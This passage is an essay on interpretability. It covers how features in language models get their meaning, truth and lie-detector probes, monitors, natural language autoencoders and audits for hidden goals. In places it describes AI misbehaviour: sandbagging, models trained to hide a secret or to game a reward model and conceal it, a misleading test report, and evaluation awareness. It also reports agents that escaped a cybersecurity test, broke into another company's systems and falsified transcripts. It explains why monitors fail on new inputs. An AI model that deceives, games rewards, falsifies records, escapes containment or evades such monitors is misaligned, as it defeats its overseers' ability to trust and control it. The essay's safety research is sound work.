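| "Le chat dort" in a Paris newspaper | yes | no | yes |
| An English menu with "crème brûlée" | no | yes | no |
| A French article in a Montreal newspaper | yes | yes | no |
| An English tax guide for people moving to Lyon | no | no | yes |

If the coordinate is active only on the first and third texts, "in French" is the only one of the three that fits. We can also raise the coordinate while the model writes English and check whether it switches to French or just adds accents. But the two kinds of evidence may disagree. Accents are a good clue to French, so a network could have a coordinate that is active whenever a text has accents and that makes later layers predict French words. The texts that activate it would suggest that it is about accents, even though its effects suggest that it is about French.

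No experiment could distinguish between certain other candidates for what a feature is about. "In French" and "in French and under a billion words long" agree on every text anyone could give a model. Facts that leave no trace in the text raise the same problem. If a French speaker and a translation program write the same sentence, the model's activations are the same for both. Interventions don't help, because an activation has the same effects whichever property we name it after.

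The structure inside the network doesn't settle the question either. Geiger and colleagues consider whether, in the network that compares two pairs of objects, the variable for the second pair represents two faces as having the same expression. This requires assuming that the inputs stand for faces. If the inputs stood for shapes, the same weights would be comparing shapes.

### Quine's rabbit and Putnam's permutation

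In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean "rabbit part", since rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is, and pointing at a rabbit also means pointing at its parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but the answer would settle the question only if the linguist already knew the word for "same". If we translate that word as "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker's answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. By adjusting several translations together, we can make either translation of "gavagai" fit everything the speakers say and do. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is right. Someone labeling a network's features can make the same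 kind of adjustment by changing the labels of several connected features at once.

Hilary Putnam's argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is more general:

1. Start with the ordinary interpretation of a language, in which each name refers to an object and each predicate applies to certain objects.
2. Rearrange the objects in any way, so that each one has a replacement.
3. Let each name refer to the replacement of the object it used to refer to.
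4. Let each predicate apply to the replacements of the objects it used to apply to.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Warsaw |
| "France" | France | Poland |
| "Warsaw" | Warsaw | France |
| "Poland" | Poland | Paris |
| "is the capital of" | (Paris, France), (Warsaw, Poland) | (Warsaw, Poland), (France, Paris) |

"Paris is the capital of France" is still true because the pair (Warsaw, Poland) is on the new list, and "Paris is the capital of Poland" is still false because (Warsaw, Paris) isn't. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, so we can't find the right interpretation by checking which sentences are true. In the same way, we can change what all of a network's variables are supposed to be about without changing a single weight, activation or intervention result.

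This is compatible with the success of vec2vec, which matched texts across two models using only the pattern of similarities. A similar method might match a model's activations for cities to places on a map, because the distances between cities form an irregular pattern, but only if we insist that distance in the layer stands for distance on the ground. Putnam's argument allows us to reinterpret that relation too.

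Putnam expected the reply that causes connect words to things, and answered that we can reinterpret the word "causes" as well. David Lewis and others objected that, on a causal theory, causation itself fixes reference, so our sentences about causation don't have to.

### Causes, roles and functions

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) surveys the main theories of representation and argues that language models meet the key conditions of each. According to informational theories, a state can represent something only if the state carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske's strict version requires the state to make a fact certain, while weaker versions require it only to make the fact more likely. In our corpus, the French coordinate is equally informative about language, accents and readership, so information alone can't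 determine which of them it represents.

A purely causal theory also cannot account for error. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example of a frog in which flies usually cause a certain neural state, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution appeals to function. If evolution preserved the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state is about flies, and the frog is mistaken when a bee causes it. In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. But some theories of this kind emphasise what produces a state and others what uses it, so they could still disagree about the coordinate that detects accents and makes the model produce French.

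Conceptual role theories instead hold that a concept gets its content from its connections to other concepts. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think this suits language models, since text is full of evidence about such connections. They note that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists. Of all these theories, this one relies most on structure. However, Putnam's rearrangement leaves every connection inside the system unchanged, so those connections can't determine what a concept refers to. Supporters can extend the roles to include the model's interactions with the world, or add a separate theory of reference, but both options require more than the model's internal structure.

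### When a model uses a correspondence

In Nicholas Shea's theory, which combines several of these ideas, a representation has some exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation or a structural match, and takes part in internal processes that help the system perform a task. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory to models that receive only text. Structural matches are easy to find, as Newman's objection shows, so Williams asks whether the model's processing responds to the relevant relations among its internal states, and whether its success depends on how well those relations match relations in the world.

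We could match the slightly different colours of neurons to objects in the world, for example, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Language models do seem to respond to some relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answered a question about Poland's capital, certain layers added a vector that changed "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector elsewhere could change "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

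It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because word statistics match the world too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of some geographical and social relations. A probe that finds these relations in a network may therefore show only that the relations were in the network's data.

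Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone knows. A model that answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks the model's training determines which task it has. Pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. Later training on human ratings rewards answers partly for being true, which gives the model a task that concerns the world. So the same internal structure could, in principle, represent patterns of word use before this later training and real capitals after it. Ruyant disagrees in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, arguing that language models represent a class of appropriate texts, not the world directly.

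An experiment could help decide what a particular structure represents. For example, texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. We could adjust a layer to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. In the nearest existing experiment, from 2023, Chen, Gan and colleagues moved models' activations for cities away from those corresponding to the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But they didn't test whether matching word statistics would improve performance. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had only learned to predict text.

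Shea's theory gives a good answer to Putnam, because it picks out relations that the system responds to and that contribute to its success. But it can't distinguish between properties that training never separated. For example, if human raters reward every answer they believe, they will reward the false ones as much as the true ones.

### Three tests on one feature

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into experiments. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Millière and Buckner explain how these conditions would apply to grammatical number. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" might do so because one of its layers represents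 the subject as plural.

To test for information, we train a probe to predict the subject's number $Z$ from the activations $h$, then measure its average loss $L$ on new sentences. Since the loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty about $Z$,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

If half the subjects are plural, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about grammatical number.

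The test for use removes this information and checks whether the model chooses worse verbs. We don't know how later layers decode grammatical number, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain while leaving other information alone. This second test is necessary because a probe can predict well without matching the system's own view. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes.

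To test for misrepresentation, we can take a case where the model wrongly continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". We check whether the probe classifies the subject as plural, then shift the activations until the probe classifies it as singular. If the model now writes "is", the layer had probably misrepresented the subject.

These tests can show that a proposed content is wrong, but only once we have proposed one. Suppose the French coordinate is inactive on "Le chat dort", which is French but has no accents. This is an error if the coordinate is about French, but not if it is about accents. The third test therefore assumes an answer to the question of what the feature is about. Millière and Buckner accept that the test needs a theory of content to determine what counts as correct. *Representation in large language models* (2025) does not include misrepresentation in its list of conditions.

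### What does a "truth" direction track?

Researchers have trained many probes to tell whether a model represents a statement as true. Levinstein and Herrmann tested an early version on LLaMA 30b in 2023. It was 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, such as "The earth orbits the sun", but 37–41% on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%.

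They also tested a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. The probes it found often detected only whether a sentence contained a negation, and were 50% to 57% accurate.

Later research explains the failure on negations. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that models represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. In the simplified example below, $g$ tracks truth, while $k$ tracks truth for affirmative statements and falsehood for negated ones.

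| Statement | $g$ | $k$ | Probe score, $g + 2k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Affirmative, false | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Negated, true | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Negated, false | −1 | 1 | 1 |

On affirmative statements alone, $g$ and $k$ always agree, so the data cannot distinguish them. This probe gives more weight to $k$ and therefore gets every negation wrong. Training on both affirmative and negated statements solves the problem.

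Newer probes do better, but they don't identify a single direction for all truths. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and in question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. The narrower directions were more effective for steering. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions in the prompt change the direction a probe learns, and that probes can fall to chance accuracy when judging a statement requires counting more than two items.

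Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection is that many other properties coincide with truth in the usual test data. These cases separate some of them.

| Statement and speaker | True? | Widely believed today? | Fits the speaker's role? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from an assistant | yes | yes | yes |
| "Humans have five senses", from an assistant | doubtful | yes | yes |
| "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", from a model playing Darwin | no | no | yes |
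| "DNA carries genetic information", from a model playing Darwin | yes | yes | no |

Several recent experiments use role-play to separate truth from what fits the role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on factual and non-factual answers in Gemma 3. In some of the training conversations, a user had told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the probe couldn't just learn which answer the model would give. They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Afterward, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, while its scores for general questions changed little. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious,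 and the scores switched with the side the model was playing. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a much smaller effect. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and tested it on false claims those figures would have believed. On the probe's scale, where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning the model to answer in character raised the score for these claims by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. This high starting score suggests that the probe partly tracks whether people have believed or asserted a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

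The two results are hard to reconcile. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own "yes" or "no", whereas Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results with the statements in the model's own message, so this difference probably isn't the whole explanation. The models and the conversations also differed. In a larger test, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they evaluated failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

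These probes seem to detect something that usually correlates with truth when a model speaks as an ordinary assistant, but that can follow the role instead when the model plays someone else. Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

It is even harder to separate truth from human belief. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its probes probably capture an overlap of the two. People label the training statements according to what they accept, so if everyone accepts a false statement, its label will be wrong. Labels therefore can't distinguish "true" from "accepted by the labelers" unless someone discovers the mistakes.

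### Concepts without names

Besides features for familiar words like "true", a network may have features that match no human word. Its training rewards any distinction that helps it predict text, whether or not people make it too. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, expect that some features won't correspond to human concepts.

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on texts and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. This activity alone would also fit the names "bridge" or "famous landmark". They named it after the Golden Gate Bridge because it reached its highest activity only for that bridge, and because amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. Another feature was active for trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. "Transit infrastructure" is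 a reasonable name for it, but the wormholes suggest that the model groups these things in its own way.

Automatic labels can hide such differences. Researchers usually judge a language model's description of a feature by how well it predicts when the feature is active. Suppose the description is "bridges", and it is tested on 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 that don't. If 45 of the first group and none of the second are about bridges, the description is right 95% of the time. The feature might have activated on the other five by mistake, or it might be about something broader that we have no word for, and the score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. If the labelling model was given only the texts that activate the feature most strongly, they may not have included any like those five.

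A low score is also ambiguous. The feature may combine unrelated things, or it may follow a consistent rule that the labelling model can't put into words. To check for such a rule, we could show people texts on which the feature is active and test whether they can learn to predict its activity on new ones. If they succeed, they have learned the concept even if they can't define it.

### Is there a fact of the matter?

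Realists hold that a feature's content is a fact about the system, whether or not anyone has interpreted it. On Shea's theory, for example, content depends on the feature's relation to the world, its role in processing and the history that shaped it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires, which would also require stable tendencies to act.

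Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever we have to attribute to it to make the best sense of its behaviour. According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a strong version of this view. Cappelen and Dever argue that we can recognise when a model answers a question, just as we can with a person, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. On this view, we can know that a model has beliefs and intentions without looking inside it.

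Pragmatists justify talk of representations on the grounds that it helps explain and predict what a system does. Harding suggests that the three tests could be part of this approach, and Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour. Fictionalists go further and treat such talk as a useful pretence.

The choice between these views affects how we read experiments. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained Llama with a more intensive method meant to give it a character's outlook. When challenged, this model defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time, although its probe scores for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. A version trained to be broadly misaligned defended false claims 56% of the time, and its probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The comparison is rough because the claims were different. An interpretationist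 would give more weight to how firmly each model defended its claims, while a realist who thought the probe had found the right variable would give more weight to the scores. A pragmatist could use the probe scores to study how training changes the model, and use its behaviour to predict how it will argue.

A pragmatist, an interpretationist and a realist could all agree that "Le chat dort", which has no accents, is a good test of whether a coordinate is about French or accents. They disagree about descriptions that no text could separate in practice, such as "in French" and "in French and under a billion words long". A pragmatist can choose the shorter description because it is easier to use, and an interpretationist because it makes better sense of the model. A realist needs a fact that favours the shorter description, and the training history can't provide one because the model never saw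 a text that long. The realist must therefore say that some properties are more natural than others, as Lewis did, or accept that the coordinate's content is partly indeterminate.

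## Which safety claims depend on finding the actual concept?

An alarm for bad behaviour only has to go off at the right times, so the engineer building it doesn't need to know whether a coordinate represents French or accents. An auditor needs to know much more to rule out a hidden goal. The table lists six kinds of safety claim, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Claim | What the evidence must fix | Evidence that would do it |
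|---|---|---|
| This monitor flags a known bad behaviour on familiar inputs | The monitor's score on each input | Error rates on fresh inputs from the same source |
| Adding this direction changes the model's behaviour | The effect of the edit on the output | Runs with the edit, without it, and with random directions |
| The monitor will also work on new inputs | What the score tracks, and whether that stays tied to the behaviour | Tests that break the usual correlations, and a reason to expect the tie to last |
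| This feature represents deception | Which variable the network uses, and what it is about | Interventions, and cases that separate deception from falsehood or role-play |
| This circuit is how the model decides | One mechanism, or a full list of alternatives | Compatible explanations from independent analysts |
| The model contains no hidden goal | Every form such a goal could take in the model | Searches that reliably find many kinds of planted goal |

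### Alarms and edits

A simple monitor takes the dot product of an activation with a probe vector and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold. Suppose we apply an invertible linear map to the network's activations and change its weights so that its outputs stay the same. Probes and steering vectors transform differently, as explained earlier, but if we adjust each accordingly, the monitor raises the same alarms and steering has the same effect. Neither vector has to correspond to one of the network's own features. A probe that mixes five concepts would work just as well if it gave the right scores.

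But we have to change the monitor along with the network. The matrix in the earlier example turned the activation (2, 3) into (2, 1). A monitor with weights (0, 1) and a threshold of 2 gives the original activation a score of 3 and raises the alarm. In the rewritten network, the adjusted weights (1, 1) also give 3, but the old weights give 1, which is too low to raise the alarm. Retraining the monitor may not restore exactly the same alarms, because the usual penalty on large weights depends on the choice of axes.

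For familiar inputs, the engineer needs to know how often the monitor errs and how common the behaviour is. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If one response in 10,000 is bad, a million responses contain 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 95 of them and about 10,000 harmless responses. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are therefore correct, and finding the right name for the direction it uses wouldn't raise that share.

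A direction that works well for monitoring a model may not work for steering it. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where a probe was accurate but pushing activations along its direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

### Refusal at three levels of evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", whose three levels are correlation, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

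To look for a correlation, we collect prompts that the model refused ($y = 1$) or answered ($y = 0$) and check whether the activation helps predict which:

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

A probe that successfully predicts refusal shows only that we can decode refusal from the layer it was trained on. For example, an earlier layer might detect harmful requests and send the result both to this layer and to whatever triggers the refusal. The probe would then work even if nothing later in the network used this layer's copy.

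An intervention replaces the activation with a chosen value $\tilde h$. We then compare the refusal rate

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$$

with the ordinary one, where "do" means that we set the value ourselves instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that the edit affects refusal on the prompts we tested. It doesn't show that the edit will work against a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals.

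A counterfactual question is about one case, such as which activation would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt $x_0$ that it complied with. Average effects can't answer this. Suppose the model refuses 100 of 200 prompts, and an edit makes it comply with 30 of those and refuse 30 of the others. The refusal rate is still 50%, although the edit changed the outcome for 60 prompts.

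Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic about edits to activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a different activation, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different drug. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To test the claim "it would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful", we need an edit that changes only the recognition of harm, and we can't choose that edit without having identified the variable that represents it.

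Investigators of real incidents need counterfactuals of this kind. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the context drove its decision (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

### When the inputs change

A monitor learns whatever separated the good and bad examples in its training data. If every deceptive answer in the data is also false, and the model was told to lie each time, the monitor could be detecting deception, falsehood or the instruction. Its test score will be the same in all three cases if the test data have the same pattern.

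Researchers have found such failures by testing probes under different conditions. Many lie-detection probes failed on models playing characters with false beliefs, and one truth probe did worse than guessing on negated statements. Reversing its outputs there would have made it right about 60% of the time, so the activations still carried information about truth that the probe decoded incorrectly.

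Monitors that use language models can be fragile in other ways. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic tested some of these oracles, including on cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. Scores moved by up to 10% when the researchers reworded the question, for instance by asking whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern instead of "Why did the assistant answer with this?" On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

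Knowing which variable a model uses to deceive would give us a reason to trust a monitor beyond its test data. If the model can't deceive without changing that variable, a monitor that reads it should catch new kinds of deception too. But the model may have a second way to produce the same behaviour, as GPT-2 does when completing names, so we also need evidence that there isn't one.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely stopped waiting for this kind of knowledge. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. Much of this work uses proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for a larger safety problem. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,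 Nanda gives Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example.

This is a sensible approach to alarms and edits, where a test on the right inputs measures what we care about. Joshi and colleagues reply that we can't tell from success on a proxy when the tool will stop working. Two monitors could both be right 99% of the time in testing, one because it reads the variable that produces the behaviour and the other because it reads a cue that usually accompanies it. Only the second would fail when the cue disappeared. Joshi and colleagues present causal analysis as a complement to the pragmatic approach, because researchers can use it to specify what has to stay the same for a result to carry over.

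A pragmatist could answer that theoretical guarantees also depend on conditions that nobody can check in a language model, such as the true number of concepts that differ between two texts. Both sides would then give much the same practical advice, which is to test on inputs where either the cue or the behaviour is present, but not both. Theory helps to choose these inputs, but neither approach helps much with a cue that nobody has thought of.

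### Is this feature deception?

Deceiving someone involves trying to give them a false belief, which isn't the same as saying something false. A car dealer can deceive a customer by truthfully saying that a car has never crashed while hiding that its engine is failing. An actor can say false things on stage without deceiving anyone. A feature that tracks falsehood would therefore fail to detect the dealer's deception and would wrongly flag the actor's lines as deceptive.

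A case from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to settle the label. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool and report the tool's results accurately. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude answered 491, which was correct, but its report was misleading because it didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

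Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated Claude's activations into text. The translations mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They also traced which SAE features influenced the answer, and found that Claude had computed 491 before using the tool and relied on that value more than on the tool's result.

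This is good evidence about where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether the activation represented deception or just a mismatch between two numbers. The difference hardly matters for an alarm, since someone should read the transcript either way, but it matters a great deal if we want to say that the model was being dishonest or to train the feature away. If the feature represents mismatches, removing it could make the model worse at noticing its own mistakes.

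### Turning activations into text

The tool in that example is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of a verbaliser $V$, which turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor $R$, which turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training reduces the average of

$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert_2^2$$

over many activations. Before this training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the two parts to work with ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each activation. Without that step, some runs produced garbled text that still allowed better and better reconstruction.

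Anthropic has used NLAs to suggest explanations for a model's behavior during audits. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's output kept mentioning the other language long before the model switched, as if the model had inferred that the user wasn't a native English speaker. This led researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. An NLA used this way can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because researchers check its suggestions against other evidence.

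Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that tools for doing this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. The tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

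Investigators still work mainly from what models write. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. As Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability.

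### What would validate a translation?

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the verbaliser's description is correct. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "mouse" for every activation about rabbits and "rabbit" for every activation about mice, and the reconstructor learned to decode the words that way. The reconstruction error would be exactly the same as for a correct translation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the general point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. According to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), users nevertheless rely mainly on the reconstruction score.

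Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the translations or putting them into French, which barely affected reconstruction. But a verbaliser that swapped the two animals would also pass that test. Editing the text is a better test. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the translation at the end of the line suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers replaced the words about rabbits with words about mice, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they scaled the difference up enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time. If the verbaliser had swapped the two animals, the edit should have steered the model away from mice.

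The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so another experiment is more convincing. A user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made odd numbers much more common. The edited words didn't include any number, so they must have affected an earlier step in the model's choice.

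NLAs also make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were also more often right. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued. But Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, unsupported details increased as the explanations became more useful. They reduced this increase by training the explanations to distinguish between whole distributions of activations instead of reconstructing one activation at a time.

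A safety monitor needs claims about what the model believes, which we can't check by reading the input as we can claims about the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried an indirect check for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is in a test. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the translations referred to a test. Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met this standard, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

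Alternatively, the verbaliser, which is a copy of the same model, might infer that this is a test from an activation that encodes only "multiple-choice chemistry question". More realistic prompts would lower the rate in that case too. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness changed the rate as expected, but the researchers made the steering vector from prompts that announced a test, so the verbaliser may have been reporting what they had added.

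*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that a reader with only the conversation can solve existing benchmarks for tools that describe a model's activations in words, and that these verbalisers often report their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's. It also reports that publicly released natural language autoencoders (NLAs) largely summarise the input. A useful control would therefore give only the conversation to another copy of the model and credit the NLA only with what it adds.

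Models with planted secrets are a still better test, because researchers know the secret and the transcript needn't reveal it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by translating the difference between each model's activations and the original model's into natural language. The method did worse than the best existing ones at detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more broadly.

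Agreement with a simpler method would also help. The J++ lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* reads concepts from each layer through a single linear map, which has little capacity to produce a made-up explanation. But it discards readouts judged to be spurious, and this filtering could explain part of any agreement between the two methods.

### Two analysts, one model

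The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system", and a circuit might serve as that documentation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would submit compatible explanations.

Mahale used GPT-2's name-completion task and varied seven choices, including how to search for the circuit, how to switch off components and how to score the result. Every option came from a published implementation. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominated and how large the circuit was. Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement.

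The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to a large circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, attributed it to a small circuit mainly in late layers. Across circuits of all sizes, 47.9% of the statements named early layers and 43.6% named late ones, so the statements from two randomly chosen combinations would contradict each other about early and late layers about 42% of the time.

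Some of this disagreement is about how many connections to include. A circuit of ten connections and one of 10,000 can look very different even if the smaller is the core of the larger. So Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The statements still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. Using the same scoring method throughout, which was the most influential choice, left 59.4% of the original pairs in disagreement.

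Mahale's circuits had almost no behaviour in common. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.015. Different circuits would be less worrying if they did the same job, as those for copying rare and common words did.

The study probably overstates how often real analysts would disagree. It weights every combination equally, whereas analysts tend to copy one another's settings, and about half the surviving combinations share one scoring method. It also covers only one small model and one task. If a regulator prescribed every setting, reports would agree more often, but mainly because the analysts had followed the same instructions. Mahale instead proposes accepting this kind of evidence only if one statement dominates across all the defensible settings. Even the loosest standard in the study requires 80%, and the most common statement reached only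 about half that.

### No hidden goal

A researcher can show that a model has a certain feature with one good example, but to show that it has no hidden goal, they have to consider every way the network could store one. A search limited to single directions could miss a goal that the network stores nonlinearly or spreads over many components. Without that limit, a search could find almost any algorithm in almost any network, as the earlier result about flexible alignment maps showed. A search that finds nothing is therefore informative only about the kinds of description it covered.

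How informative it is to find nothing depends on how often the search would find a hidden goal if the model had one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the search finds such goals half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 5%. If it finds them 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. We can estimate the success rate by planting goals in other models, but only if the planted goals resemble those that might arise by accident.

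Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system gave those recipes higher scores. AI agents with an NLA could discover the underlying motive even without the training data. SAEs revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but didn't reliably help agents find the motive.

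The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific habits but not the scoring system. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read, and could honestly report no sign of a hidden motive. Nanda therefore thinks that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

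Developers do make claims of absence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, how the company trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment depends on much the same ability to detect misalignment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

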